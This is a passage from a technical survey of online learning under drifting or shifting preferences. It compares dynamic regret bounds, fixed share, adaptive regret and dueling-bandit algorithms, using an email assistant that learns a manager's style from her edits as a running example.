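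$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \le \frac{W^2 + 4W P_T}{2\eta} + 2\eta R^2 T.$$

Small steps make the first term large, because the estimate lags behind the person. Large steps make the second term large, because each correction pulls the estimate too far. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{W^2 + 4W P_T} / (2R\sqrt{T})$, and with it

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le \frac{2R}{\alpha} \sqrt{T \left( W^2 + 4W P_T \right)} + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t.$$

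When $P_T = 0$ and the preference vector has length $W$, this bound equals $T$ times the average-regret bound for the perceptron in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), so allowing for drift does not weaken the bound when preferences stay fixed.

The bound is derived by combining the feedback model of Shivaswamy and Joachims with Zinkevich's argument, and is not a published theorem. The closest published result is in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018), which applies Zinkevich's bound to an expert whose objective changes but who always picks the best option (α = 1). The paper fixes the step size without regard to the path length $P_T$, so its limit on total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ times $P_T$. The average loss then vanishes only if $P_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. With the step size tuned to $P_T$, it is enough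 for $P_T$ to grow more slowly than $T$.

### A sudden reversal and a slow drift of the same length

Suppose $T$ = 10,000, $R = W = 1$, α = 0.5, and there is no slack. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so no proposal can lose more than 2. The limit on the average loss is $0.04\sqrt{1 + 4P_T}$, which gives:

| Change in preferences | Path length ($P_T$) | Average loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 |
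| One complete reversal | 2 | 0.12 |
| A thousand steps of 0.002 | 2 | 0.12 |
| A step of 0.01 every round | about 100 | 0.80 |

An overnight reversal and a slow drift with the same path length have the same bound, even though the slow drift led to far less loss in the email example. The bound also limits only the total loss, which can be up to 1,200 for a path length of 2. After a reversal, a learner could produce 600 exactly wrong drafts in a row and still satisfy it.

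The email assistant shows how slowly such a learner can react. Its feature vectors have length up to $\sqrt{2}$, so the step size tuned to one reversal in 10,000 emails is about 0.0106. Suppose its estimate is exactly right, (0.8, 0.6), just before the manager reverses her preferences. She then changes every draft of (1, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5), and each edit lowers both weights by 0.0159. The formality weight becomes negative only after 38 edits, so the assistant writes 38 short, formal emails after the reversal. The loss is 2.8 per draft, or about 106 in total.

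The same step size limits the damage from a single bad edit, which also lowers each weight by only 0.0159.

### Drift that never stops

If the preference vector moves by $\varepsilon$ in every round, the path length is $\varepsilon(T-1)$. The bound on the average loss then levels off at

$$\frac{4R}{\alpha} \sqrt{W\varepsilon}$$

as $T$ grows. In the numerical example this is $8\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving the limit requires a quarter of the drift. A limit of 0.1 requires steps no longer than about 0.00016, and for steps of 0.0625 or more, the bound is no better than the worst possible loss. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for data whose distribution drifts. Its dynamic regret is sublinear if the shift per round shrinks like some negative power of $T$, however small the power.

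The guessing problem that Shivaswamy and Joachims used for fixed preferences can be adapted to prove that the loss itself must level off, not just its upper bound. Suppose there are $m$ features, which come up in turn, so that each returns after $m$ rounds. As before, the person always answers with the opposite of the learner's +1 or −1. In hindsight, a drifting preference vector with entries between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$ explains every reply, because each entry has $m$ rounds to move gradually from the value that explains one reply to the value that explains the next.

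The whole vector moves by at most $2/m$ per round, but the learner loses $2/\sqrt{m}$ in every round. For a drift of 0.01, $m$ is 200 and the learner loses 0.14 per round indefinitely, even though every correction is the best possible answer. The upper bound for perfect corrections is 0.40, so the unavoidable worst-case loss at this rate of drift is between 0.14 and 0.40 per round.

The construction needs 200 features. With only two, as in the email example, it forces a loss of about 0.014 at the same rate of drift. The upper bound does not depend on the number of features, so it may be far too high for a person whose preferences depend on only a few features.

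One of Bärmann and colleagues' experiments had a similar permanent loss. A simulated delivery company chose which customers to serve and in what order, and the learner tried to infer its costs and revenues. Every round, the researchers redrew the costs within 10% of their normal values and the revenues within 20%. The learner's average loss fell quickly but did not approach zero. Because the costs and revenues fluctuated around fixed values, the learner ended up with a sensible compromise. But if a person's preferences keep moving in one direction, a compromise between old and new preferences soon becomes outdated.

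### Choosing a step size without knowing the path length

The best step size depends on $P_T$, which nobody knows in advance, and a bad guess can make the limit on average loss much higher. The table gives this limit in the same example for three step sizes, each tuned to a different path length.

| Step size | $P_T = 0$ | $P_T = 2$ | $P_T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, tuned to 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
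| 0.015, tuned to 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
| 0.1, tuned to 100 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

No draft can lose more than 2, so the entries of 8.0 and 2.7 guarantee nothing. A learner tuned to fixed preferences has no guarantee under steady drift. If it is tuned to steady drift and preferences turn out to be fixed, its limit on loss is ten times as high as necessary.

*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) solves this problem with Ader, a method that runs several copies of gradient descent in parallel. Each copy's step size is twice the previous one's, so one of them is always close to the best step size. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and Ader needs eight for 10,000 rounds. It acts on a weighted average of the copies' estimates and, after each round, gives more weight to the copies with lower losses.

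With corrections, the assistant can use $-w \cdot z_t$ as the loss of an estimate $w$ in round $t$. It can calculate this loss for all eight copies from one edit, so the manager doesn't have to edit eight drafts. The derivation step that uses $w_t \cdot z_t \le 0$ also still holds, because the assistant writes the draft that scores highest under the averaged estimate.

Ader's total regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1 + P_T)}$ for every path, without knowing the path length $P_T$ in advance. A single copy of gradient descent with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ has a bound of order $\sqrt{T}(1 + P_T)$. With a path length of 100, the factor that depends on the path is about 10 for Ader and 101 for the single copy. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a better rate than Ader's for all convex losses, apart from constant factors.

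Those constant factors are large in the example. Inserting the numbers into Zhang and colleagues' theorem and dividing by α gives a limit on the average loss of 0.29 for fixed preferences, 0.35 for a path length of 2, and 1.33 for a path length of 100. With a step size tuned to the true path length, the limits were 0.04, 0.12 and 0.80. Not knowing the path length therefore raises the limit by the largest factor when preferences barely change, although part of the difference comes from looser steps in the proof.

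A limit on total regret over 10,000 emails can still allow many mistakes just after a manager changes her mind. Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, obtain nearly the same rate, $\sqrt{T(\log T + P_T)}$, with a method whose guarantee on dynamic regret also applies to any interval of rounds. The method runs copies of a learner with different lifetimes, so some copies use only data from after a change.

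All of these methods may change their estimate after every correction. If the manager dislikes a style that keeps shifting, each change adds to the loss. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* analyses learners that incur a fixed penalty whenever their choice changes, however small the change. Its bound is of the order of the larger of $T^{2/3} P_T^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds and a path length of 2, $T^{2/3} P_T^{1/3}$ is about 585, compared with 173 for $\sqrt{T(1 + P_T)}$.

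### Measuring change in the losses instead

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2015) measure how much the loss functions change, not how far the comparator moves. If $f_t$ is the loss function in round $t$, their measure is an upper limit $V_T$ on

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{w} \left| f_t(w) - f_{t-1}(w) \right|.$$

Zhang, Lu and Zhou report dynamic regret of order $T^{2/3} V_T^{1/3}$ for convex losses, using gradient descent that restarts periodically. When the losses curve upwards strongly enough around their minimum, the rate improves to about $\sqrt{T V_T}$. The learner has to know the limit $V_T$ beforehand, and its guarantee doesn't improve if the losses change less than this limit allows.

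This measure suits problems where the learner faces the same options in every round. If the email assistant always had the same drafts to choose from, and the loss of a draft were minus its utility to the manager, then a step in her preference vector would change the losses by at most $R$ times the step's length. $V_T$ could therefore be as low as $R P_T$. But the assistant never sees these losses, only the manager's edits.

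The losses the learner can calculate, $-w \cdot z_t$, can change a lot even when a user's preferences stay the same. Suppose she always likes short, formal emails, and her edits alternate between shortening a draft, with correction vector (1, 0), and making one more formal, with correction vector (0, 1). The path length is zero, but for estimates $w$ of length up to 1, the loss changes by up to 1.41 from one edit to the next. $V_T$ and the limit on regret therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

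Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also use a different benchmark. They compare the learner with the minimiser of each round's loss, which in this case is a vector pointing in the direction of the latest edit. After an edit that only shortens a draft, that vector would give formality no weight. Zhang, Lu and Zhou warn that minimising regret against this benchmark leads to overfitting when the losses vary at random around something stable. Path length is therefore the more natural measure for corrections, because it can be applied to the preferences themselves.

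### A cap on change in each round

A separate line of theory limits the change in every round and describes how often the learner will be wrong at any given time. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study a learner that assigns yes-or-no labels to random examples while the correct labelling rule slowly changes. In each round, the new rule disagrees with the previous one on a random example with probability at most $\Delta$.

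A simple method is to fit a rule to only the last $m$ examples. The older of these are out of date, which adds an error of about $m\Delta/2$ on average. Having only $m$ examples adds another error of about $d/m$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible rules is. For rules based on the sign of $w \cdot z$, $d$ equals the number of features. The sum of the two errors is smallest, of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, when $m$ is about $\sqrt{2d/\Delta}$.

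Earlier work that Hanneke and colleagues summarise removes the logarithmic factor and proves that, for some common kinds of rule, no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. As with the bound for corrections, a constant drift leaves a constant error, and the drift must fall to a quarter to halve the error.

As a rough example, suppose the manager's preference vector turns by 0.01 per round and the assistant has to guess which of two random drafts she would prefer. With two features, the old and new vectors rank about 0.3% of random pairs differently. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best window is about 35 pairs, and the assistant would guess wrongly about 11% of the time. Many of these errors would matter little to her, since they would mostly involve drafts she likes almost equally. Regret gives such errors less weight than an error rate does.

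Hanneke and colleagues also show how to choose the window without knowing the rate of drift. Their method uses the longest recent history for which a single rule makes few errors, both on the whole history and on each more recent part of it. When the rule changes quickly, old examples conflict with new ones, so the window shrinks. The error is nearly as low as if the learner had known every $\Delta$ in advance. The rates can vary over time, and the rule can even change completely in some rounds.

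An assistant could apply the same idea by looking for the longest run of recent edits that one preference vector explains. But the guarantee would not directly apply, because it assumes independent examples from the same distribution. The manager edits the assistant's own drafts, so the assistant's mistakes affect what it sees next. Finding the rule with the fewest errors can also take a very long time. For linear rules, Hanneke and colleagues give a fast method with nearly the same error, but only for examples spread uniformly in all directions.

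### Forgetting by discounting

A window gives each correction either full weight or none. Discounting reduces the weight gradually, and it requires only one extra multiplication in the perceptron:

$$w_{t+1} = \gamma w_t + z_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Since $w_t \cdot z_t$ is still never positive, the squared length of the new estimate is at most $\gamma^2 \lVert w_t \rVert^2 + 4R^2$, so the estimate's length never exceeds $2R/\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}$. For γ = 0.99 this limit is about $14R$, while the length of an ordinary perceptron's estimate can reach $200R$ after 10,000 rounds. Discounting therefore stops a long history from slowing the learner's recovery, much as $\Pi_W$ does.

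If the estimate shrinks in every round, rather than only when the person makes a correction, a single mistaken correction can reverse it after a long run of accepted drafts. Suppose the manager sends 500 drafts unedited and the assistant multiplies its estimate by 0.99 each time. The proportions between the weights stay the same, so the drafts do too, but the estimate shrinks to less than 1% of its previous length, which in the email example is at most about 0.13. If she then pastes in a reply meant for a friend, with correction vector (−1.5, −1.5), that mistake almost entirely determines the new estimate. The next draft will be long and friendly, although she was content with the opposite for 500 emails.

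The shifting perceptron of Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2007), a classification method, avoids this problem. It shrinks its old weights only when it makes a mistake, just before it adds the new example, so its weights stay the same during long periods without mistakes.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Ordinary DPO gives all pairs the same weight and assumes that one fixed reward function explains them. Son and colleagues point out that if preferences changed while the data were being collected, ordinary DPO treats the change as label noise.

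Their version, NS-DPO, assumes that each pair has a date $t_i$ and minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \gamma^{T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\left( h_\theta(x_i, a_i, a'_i) \right).$$

The function $h_\theta$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response $a_i$ compared with the other response, $a'_i$, and $\sigma$ converts this into a probability. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

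Suppose there is one pair per time step and preferences reverse after 1,000 pairs. With equal weights, the new preferences have as much total weight as the old ones only after another 1,000 pairs. With γ = 0.99, this takes 69 pairs. But the memory is also shorter, so even an unlimited history carries only about as much information as 200 equally weighted pairs. A good value of γ therefore depends on the rate of drift, just as a good step size does.

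Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of the final model when its preferences are linear in known features. They assume a limit on the total drift but allow large changes at any time. For their experiments, they built datasets with changing preferences from existing data, including survey answers from different groups in GlobalOpinionsQA and the response pairs in UltraFeedback. In some tests they switched, suddenly or gradually, between two reward models that score qualities such as safety and reasoning differently. They report that NS-DPO clearly outperformed DPO when preferences drifted and matched it otherwise.

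These tests simulated changing preferences by switching the group or reward model, and no person in them changed their mind. NS-DPO also differs from an assistant that learns from daily edits. It trains once on a dated log to match the preferences at the end of that log, and the deployed model then stays fixed. If those preferences change again, somebody has to retrain the model.

### Tests of learners that follow a changing objective

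Bärmann and colleagues tested gradual and sudden changes on a simplified street map of Chicago. Sixty simulated drivers set out five minutes apart, each taking the fastest route to a random destination. After seeing each route, the learner updated its estimate of the travel times on all streets. In one version, traffic on the busiest 5% of streets built up over half an hour until travel times doubled, stayed at that level for about an hour, and then cleared. In another, travel times on the same streets suddenly became 1,000 times as long and returned to normal two hours later.

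The gradual congestion hardly affected the learner's performance. The sudden congestion made the error rise sharply and then fall quickly, but the average error at the end of the test was still about eight times as high as with constant travel times. This does not show that sudden changes are harder than gradual ones of the same length, because the sudden change was also several hundred times as large. A fair comparison would have doubled the travel times in both versions.

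*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025), a single-author preprint, varies the amount of drift more systematically. It considers an organisation that repeatedly divides limited resources according to hidden priorities. For each possible set of priorities, the learner measures how far the observed decision is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum, and it takes gradient steps to reduce that discrepancy. The bound on dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{T}(1 + V_T)$, where $V_T$ is the path length rather than the change in the losses. This is Zinkevich's rate, which is weaker than Ader's when the path is long.

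Cha tests the method on two small synthetic problems, each with three hidden priorities. In the first, five recipients share two resources. The second is a simple model of dispatching energy through a network. Some of the results use "healthcare" and "energy" as shorthand labels, but Cha used no data from hospitals or power grids.

| Problem | Path length | Average error in the estimated priorities | Total loss from decisions |
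|---|---|---|---|
| Resource sharing | 0.915 | 0.90 | 444 |
| Resource sharing | 1.831 | 1.18 | 827 |
| Resource sharing | 3.661 | 1.79 | 1,941 |
| Network dispatch | 0.915 | 1.78 | 626 |
| Network dispatch | 1.831 | 1.96 | 1,279 |
| Network dispatch | 3.661 | 2.58 | 2,410 |

Errors and losses rose with the path length in both problems, even though the decisions in this test contained no noise. When the path was four times as long, the loss from decisions was roughly four times as large. Cha warns against inferring a general law from only three levels of drift. The theorem bounds a different quantity, the discrepancy that the learner minimises, so these losses neither confirm nor contradict its rate.

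In other tests, the priorities also changed abruptly. Larger shocks caused larger immediate errors and higher total losses afterwards. After the largest shock, the learner took about 146 rounds to recover in the resource-sharing problem and had not recovered after 200 rounds in the network problem. Cha lists the recovery times for smaller shocks as zero, but these are harder to interpret because in the network problem the later error was at least as large as the initial jump in error for every size of shock.

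Cha's method, which links neighbouring rounds, was compared with fitting a single set of priorities to all rounds and with fitting each round separately. All three were tested with drift, noise and a shock. In the resource-sharing problem, fitting each round separately gave about the same average error in the priorities as linking them (1.30 and 1.32), but the total loss from decisions was 1,917 instead of 1,215. The separate estimates moved 58 times as far in total as the true priorities, because the method treated noise as real change. In the network problem they moved 95 times as far. The single estimate didn't move, and its losses were the highest in both problems, at 2,480 and 3,447.

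## What can be guaranteed when preferences jump?

If a learner knows when each jump happens, it can start over at that round, so a few jumps add little to its total loss. If it doesn't know, it has to keep some weight on preferences it has already rejected, in case the person adopts them later. Guarantees exist for this case too, but they are weaker and allow many bad proposals just after a jump.

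### When the person announces each shift

Suppose the manager tells the assistant whenever she changes her mind, and the assistant then resets the preference perceptron's estimate to zero. With $S$ shifts, the $T$ rounds fall into $S+1$ blocks of lengths $T_0, \dots, T_S$. Her preferences stay fixed within each block, so the perceptron's usual bound applies there. If her preference vector is never longer than $W$ and her corrections are strictly α-informative, the total dynamic regret is at most

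$$\frac{2RW}{\alpha} \sum_{i=0}^{S} \sqrt{T_i} \;\le\; \frac{2RW}{\alpha} \sqrt{(S+1)\,T}.$$

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when all blocks have the same length. In the numerical example from the previous section ($T$ = 10,000, $R = W = 1$, α = 0.5), the limit is 400 with no shifts, about 566 with one and 800 with three.

A few jumps add little to the perceptron's limit on loss because the limit for each block grows with the square root of the block's length. Halving a 10,000-round block reduces its limit from 400 to 283, so the two halves have a combined limit of 566. One shift therefore adds at most 166 over 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.02 per round.

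The size of the jump makes no difference, because the reset discards everything the assistant has learned. Restarts are therefore a poor response to frequent small changes. If the preference vector moves in a thousand small steps and the assistant resets at each one, the limit rises to about 12,650. If those steps covered a total distance of 2, the path-length bound for the same drift was 1,200.

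In general, no learner can improve on the restart bound, even if it knows when each shift happens. Shivaswamy and Joachims's guessing problem forces a loss of $2/\sqrt{n}$ per round over $n$ rounds, and an adversary can start a new instance of it in each block. If the blocks are equally long, the total loss is $2\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, which equals the upper bound for $R = W = \alpha = 1$.

That construction needs as many features as a block has rounds. With only a few features, the assistant can do better by restarting the method of Cai and colleagues at each shift. The method's total loss for fixed preferences is at most $22d/\alpha$. For two features and α = 0.5, the loss is at most 88 per block, however long the blocks are, so at most 176 for one shift (two blocks) and 352 for three (four blocks). Restarting also restores the long steps that the method would otherwise have used up.

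Like the path-length bound, a limit of 566 on the total loss would by itself allow a long run of bad proposals, in this case 283 exactly wrong ones in a row after the jump. The restarted perceptron avoids this because its bound holds after any number of rounds. It loses at most $4\sqrt{n}$ in the first $n$ rounds after a reset, so it can make at most four exactly wrong proposals in a row right after the reset. This guarantee assumes that the manager announces her change of mind immediately. If she announces it 50 rounds late, the assistant can lose up to 100 more.

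### Returning weight to rejected hypotheses

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied unannounced shifts for a learner with a list of $N$ hypotheses, which this literature calls experts. Their method, fixed share, gives each hypothesis $i$ a weight $p_{t,i}$, and the weights add up to 1. After each round, the learner calculates the loss $\ell_{t,i}$ that each hypothesis would have had. It then reduces the weights of those that did badly and rescales the results:

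$$v_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}}{\sum_j p_{t,j}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,j}}}.$$

So far this is the standard method for fixed preferences. Fixed share adds one more step, in which each hypothesis gives up a fraction $\rho$ of its weight, to be divided equally among the others:

$$p_{t+1,i} = (1-\rho)\, v_{t,i} + \frac{\rho}{N-1}\,(1 - v_{t,i}).$$

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that the manager wants short, formal emails or that she wants long, friendly ones. Each edit halves the weight of the hypothesis it contradicts, before rescaling. After 100 edits towards short, formal emails, the standard method gives the first hypothesis $2^{100}$ times as much weight as the second. If the manager then reverses her preferences, it takes another 100 edits just to make the two weights equal again.

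With $\rho$ = 0.01, the weight on the rejected hypothesis never falls below about 2%. After the reversal, six edits raise it to 65%, and the next draft is long and friendly. A single mistaken edit would raise it only to about 5%.

The sharing step, like discounting in every round, can cause problems when the manager is satisfied. After 100 unedited drafts, the weight of the short, formal style would drop from 98% to 56%, and one mistaken edit would then make the assistant switch to another style. The assistant can avoid this by updating only when she edits. The guarantee still holds, because a person whose corrections are strictly α-informative leaves a draft alone only if it is already the best.

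### What fixed share guarantees

Switching regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best sequence of hypotheses that changes at most $S$ times. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, state Herbster and Warmuth's bound for the mix loss, $-\ln \sum_i p_{t,i} e^{-\ell_{t,i}}$. This loss suits hypotheses that predict with probabilities. If a hypothesis's own loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's response, the mix loss is minus the logarithm of the weighted average probability. The switching regret is then at most

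$$\ln N + S \ln(N-1) + S \ln\frac{1}{\rho} + (T - S - 1) \ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The first term accounts for the extra loss from finding a good hypothesis at the start, and the second for finding a new one after each switch. The last two terms arise because the learner does not know when the switches happen. For four hypotheses, one switch in 10,000 rounds and $\rho$ = 0.0001, the bound is 12.7, compared with 1.4 for fixed preferences. Most of the increase (9.2) comes from the third term.

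Losses measured in utility lead to a weaker bound. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that a nearly identical rule has switching regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(S+1)\,T}{2} \left( \ln N + \ln\frac{eT}{S+1} \right)}$$

if its two parameters suit the number of switches and rounds. They also show that the learner can get essentially the same bound without sharing, by never letting any weight fall below a small minimum.

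An assistant can apply this to corrections by using candidate preference vectors as its hypotheses. As with Ader, it gives each vector $w$ the loss $-w \cdot z_t$ and proposes the best draft under the weighted average of the vectors. In the numerical example, these losses run from −2 to 2, which makes the bound four times as large, and dividing by α then doubles it.

If four candidates include the manager's old and new vectors, the total loss over 10,000 rounds with one unannounced shift is at most about 2,640, or 0.26 per round. The limit with an announcement was 566. This combination of results is not a published theorem, and some of the difference comes from the conversion rather than the missing announcement.

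Four candidates will rarely include a real person's preferences. With two features, 360 vectors of length 1, spaced one degree apart, come close to every possible direction. Using them raises the limit from 0.26 to 0.31 per round, plus up to 0.035 for the remaining inaccuracy. The limit rises so little because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, $N$. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

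Herbster and Warmuth (2001), in *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, avoid the list by converting bounds for a fixed linear predictor into bounds for a shifting one. After each round they project the estimate back into a suitable region, so it never moves too far to recover. The gradient method in the previous section used $\Pi_W$ for the same purpose.

### Limiting the loss on every interval

Adaptive regret on an interval from round $r$ to round $s$ is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best single hypothesis for that interval. A learner with low adaptive regret on every interval therefore does nearly as well between consecutive jumps as the best single hypothesis for that stretch, wherever the jumps fall.

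One way to achieve this is to start a new learner in every round and run them all in parallel. The learner that starts in round $r$ uses no earlier data, so on the interval from $r$ to $s$ it performs as well as one restarted at exactly the right moment. A second layer of weights combines the learners and favours those with low recent losses. In the version that Adamskiy and colleagues analyse, the learner that starts in round $t$ receives a weight of $1/t$, and the older ones share the rest. The total regret on an interval is then at most the new learner's own regret plus the regret added by having to find it among the others.

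For the mix loss, Adamskiy and colleagues prove that if each learner uses the standard weighting method, this collection makes the same predictions as fixed share with a sharing rate of $(N-1)/(Nt)$. A new learner spreads its weight evenly over all hypotheses, including those that the older learners have rejected, which has the same effect as the sharing step. Fixed share can therefore replace thousands of separate learners. With this rate, the adaptive regret on an interval ending in round $s$ is at most $\ln N + \ln s$.

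They also find that the exact worst case for fixed share is an abrupt shift, where one hypothesis fails completely in the round before the interval and then becomes the only good one. Its weight at the start of the interval is just the share it received from the others, $\rho/(N-1)$. A larger $\rho$ therefore reduces the first loss after the shift, but it adds to the loss in every later round. Every algorithm faces this trade-off, because its worst-case adaptive regret is at least that of fixed share with some schedule of sharing rates.

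For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues limit adaptive regret to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2} \ln(eN\tau)}$$

on all intervals of up to $\tau$ rounds, where the learner has to choose $\tau$ in advance. In the email example with four candidates and $\tau$ = 1,000, this limits the loss in the 1,000 rounds after a shift to about 545. The limit of 2,640 on the total guarantees nothing about those rounds, since the worst possible loss in them is 2,000. But for $\tau$ = 50, the adaptive bound is about 100, which is also no better than the worst possible loss. The first 50 or so proposals after an unannounced jump therefore have no useful guarantee, although a learner may recover much faster in practice, as in the six-edit example.

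The perceptron's proof may not hold for copies run in parallel, because it requires $w_t \cdot z_t \le 0$, which is guaranteed only for the estimate that produced the proposal. Copies that would have proposed something else may already agree with the correction, and adding it could make their estimates too long. Gradient descent within a bounded region doesn't require this inequality, so it is a safer choice for the copies, as in Ader.

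### When the learner has to supply both options

Dueling bandits are a model of learning from pairwise choices. There are $K$ options, and in each round the learner picks two and observes which one wins. In the email example, the assistant would write drafts in two of $K$ fixed styles and the manager would choose one. Option $a$ beats option $b$ in round $t$ with probability $P_t(a,b)$, and the gap between them is

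$$\delta_t(a,b) = P_t(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A Condorcet winner $a^*_t$ is an option that beats each of the others with probability above one half. Dynamic regret adds up the average gap between this winner and the two options the learner picked, and it grows by at most one half per round.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures of change. One is the number of times $S$ that any of the probabilities change. The other is the total variation,

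$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{a,b} \left| P_t(a,b) - P_{t-1}(a,b) \right|.$$

Saha and Gupta's algorithm, DEX3.S, uses two players, each of which chooses one option and earns a reward if it wins. After each round, the algorithm adds a little weight to every option, as fixed share does. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ if $S$ is known and $(KV_T)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ if $V_T$ is known. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. If $S$ is unknown, their bound rises to $(S+1)\sqrt{KT}$.

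Both measures can greatly exaggerate the difficulty. If the manager always likes short, formal emails best but keeps changing her mind about which of two other styles is worse, $S$ and $V_T$ can grow in every round. In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) therefore count only changes of the Condorcet winner, $S_{\text{CW}}$. Their algorithm of the same name has regret of order $K\sqrt{(S_{\text{CW}}+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't need $S_{\text{CW}}$ or any other measure of change as input.

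ANACONDA compares random pairs of options and eliminates an option once another has beaten it clearly enough over some interval. An eliminated option may later become the best, and the algorithm could not detect this without testing that option again. It therefore schedules replays at random, during which it brings all options back. If an episode has lasted $n$ rounds, a replay of length $m$ starts with probability $1/\sqrt{mn}$. After 1,000 rounds, for example, the chance is about 0.4% per round for a replay of length 64 and 0.1% for one of length 1,024. When every option has been eliminated at some point in the episode, the algorithm starts a new episode with all options. With high probability, this happens only if the winner has changed.

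The rate is optimal in $S_{\text{CW}}$ and $T$ up to logarithmic factors, but it may be too high by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. The logarithmic factor is $(\log T)^3$, which is about 780 for 10,000 rounds. At that length the bound is far above the worst possible regret, so the theorem describes how regret grows over very long periods but gives no useful guarantee for a year's emails.

### Tracking only the shifts that matter

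Even a change of winner may be harmless if the old favourite remains nearly as good. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can ignore such changes. An option has significant regret on an interval if its gaps to the winner in each round add up to at least $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $n$ is the interval's last round number minus its first.

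With three options, one that trails the winner by 0.5 reaches this threshold after about 12 rounds, and one that trails by 0.1 reaches it after about 300. A significant shift happens when each option has had significant regret on at least one interval since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option has not had significant regret, and a learner that always picked it would lose little, however often the winner changed.

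The aim is regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde{S}+1)T}$, where $\tilde{S}$ is the number of significant shifts and the learner doesn't know it. Whether this is possible depends on which of these conditions the preferences satisfy in every round:

- **Condorcet condition:** some option is at least as likely to win as to lose against each of the others.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity (SST):** the options have an order, and if $a$ ranks above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $\delta_t(a,c) \ge \max\{\delta_t(a,b), \delta_t(b,c)\}$.
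- **Stochastic triangle inequality (STI):** for the same ranking, $\delta_t(a,c) \le \delta_t(a,b) + \delta_t(b,c)$.

Suk and Agarwal prove that the aim is achievable, up to logarithmic factors, if SST and STI both hold. It is impossible if only one of them holds, or only the Condorcet condition. In those cases, every algorithm has regret of at least $T/8$ for some preferences over three options with no significant shift.

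An example with three lengths of email illustrates their proof for SST without STI. Every morning the manager tosses a coin to decide whether she prefers shorter or longer emails that day. On a short day she barely prefers short to medium and medium to long, but she always chooses short over long. On a long day her preferences reverse. Medium is safe because it is always almost as good as that day's favorite. But averaged over the coin tosses, she chooses each length over each other length exactly half the time, so the assistant cannot learn from her choices which length is safe. If it settles on medium by luck, it will fail with another manager whose choices look the same but for whom short is the safe length.

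STI rules this out because if medium is almost as good as both short and long, then short and long must also be close to each other, and no choice is much worse than another. A second construction satisfies STI but not SST. In it, the safe option is very slightly worse than both others, which take turns beating each other with certainty.

This is consistent with ANACONDA's guarantee. The manager's favourite changes on about half of all mornings, so $S_{\text{CW}}$ is about $T/2$, and the bound in terms of $S_{\text{CW}}$ is too large to guarantee anything.

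If the chance of winning is a symmetric, increasing function of the difference in utility, SST always holds but STI can fail, although Kleine Buening and Saha state that both hold. Suppose a utility difference of 1 leads to a win 51% of the time and a difference of 2 leads to a win 99% of the time. For three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the two smaller gaps are 0.01 each, so STI allows a gap of at most 0.02 between the first and last options, but the actual gap is 0.49. A person who overlooks small differences but reliably notices large ones could behave like this. The logistic function, a common choice in preference models, satisfies both conditions.

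### The cost of being ready for change

Suk and Agarwal tested their algorithm, METASWIFT, on simulated preferences that satisfy SST and STI. It resembles ANACONDA but keeps one candidate in every comparison, which removes the extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$. They compared it with ANACONDA, random choice and Interleaved Filtering, a method for fixed preferences. Each test had ten options and 50,000 rounds, and each change shuffled the ranking of the options. The table shows the average dynamic regret over 50 trials.

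| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Random choice | 18,688 | 18,684 |

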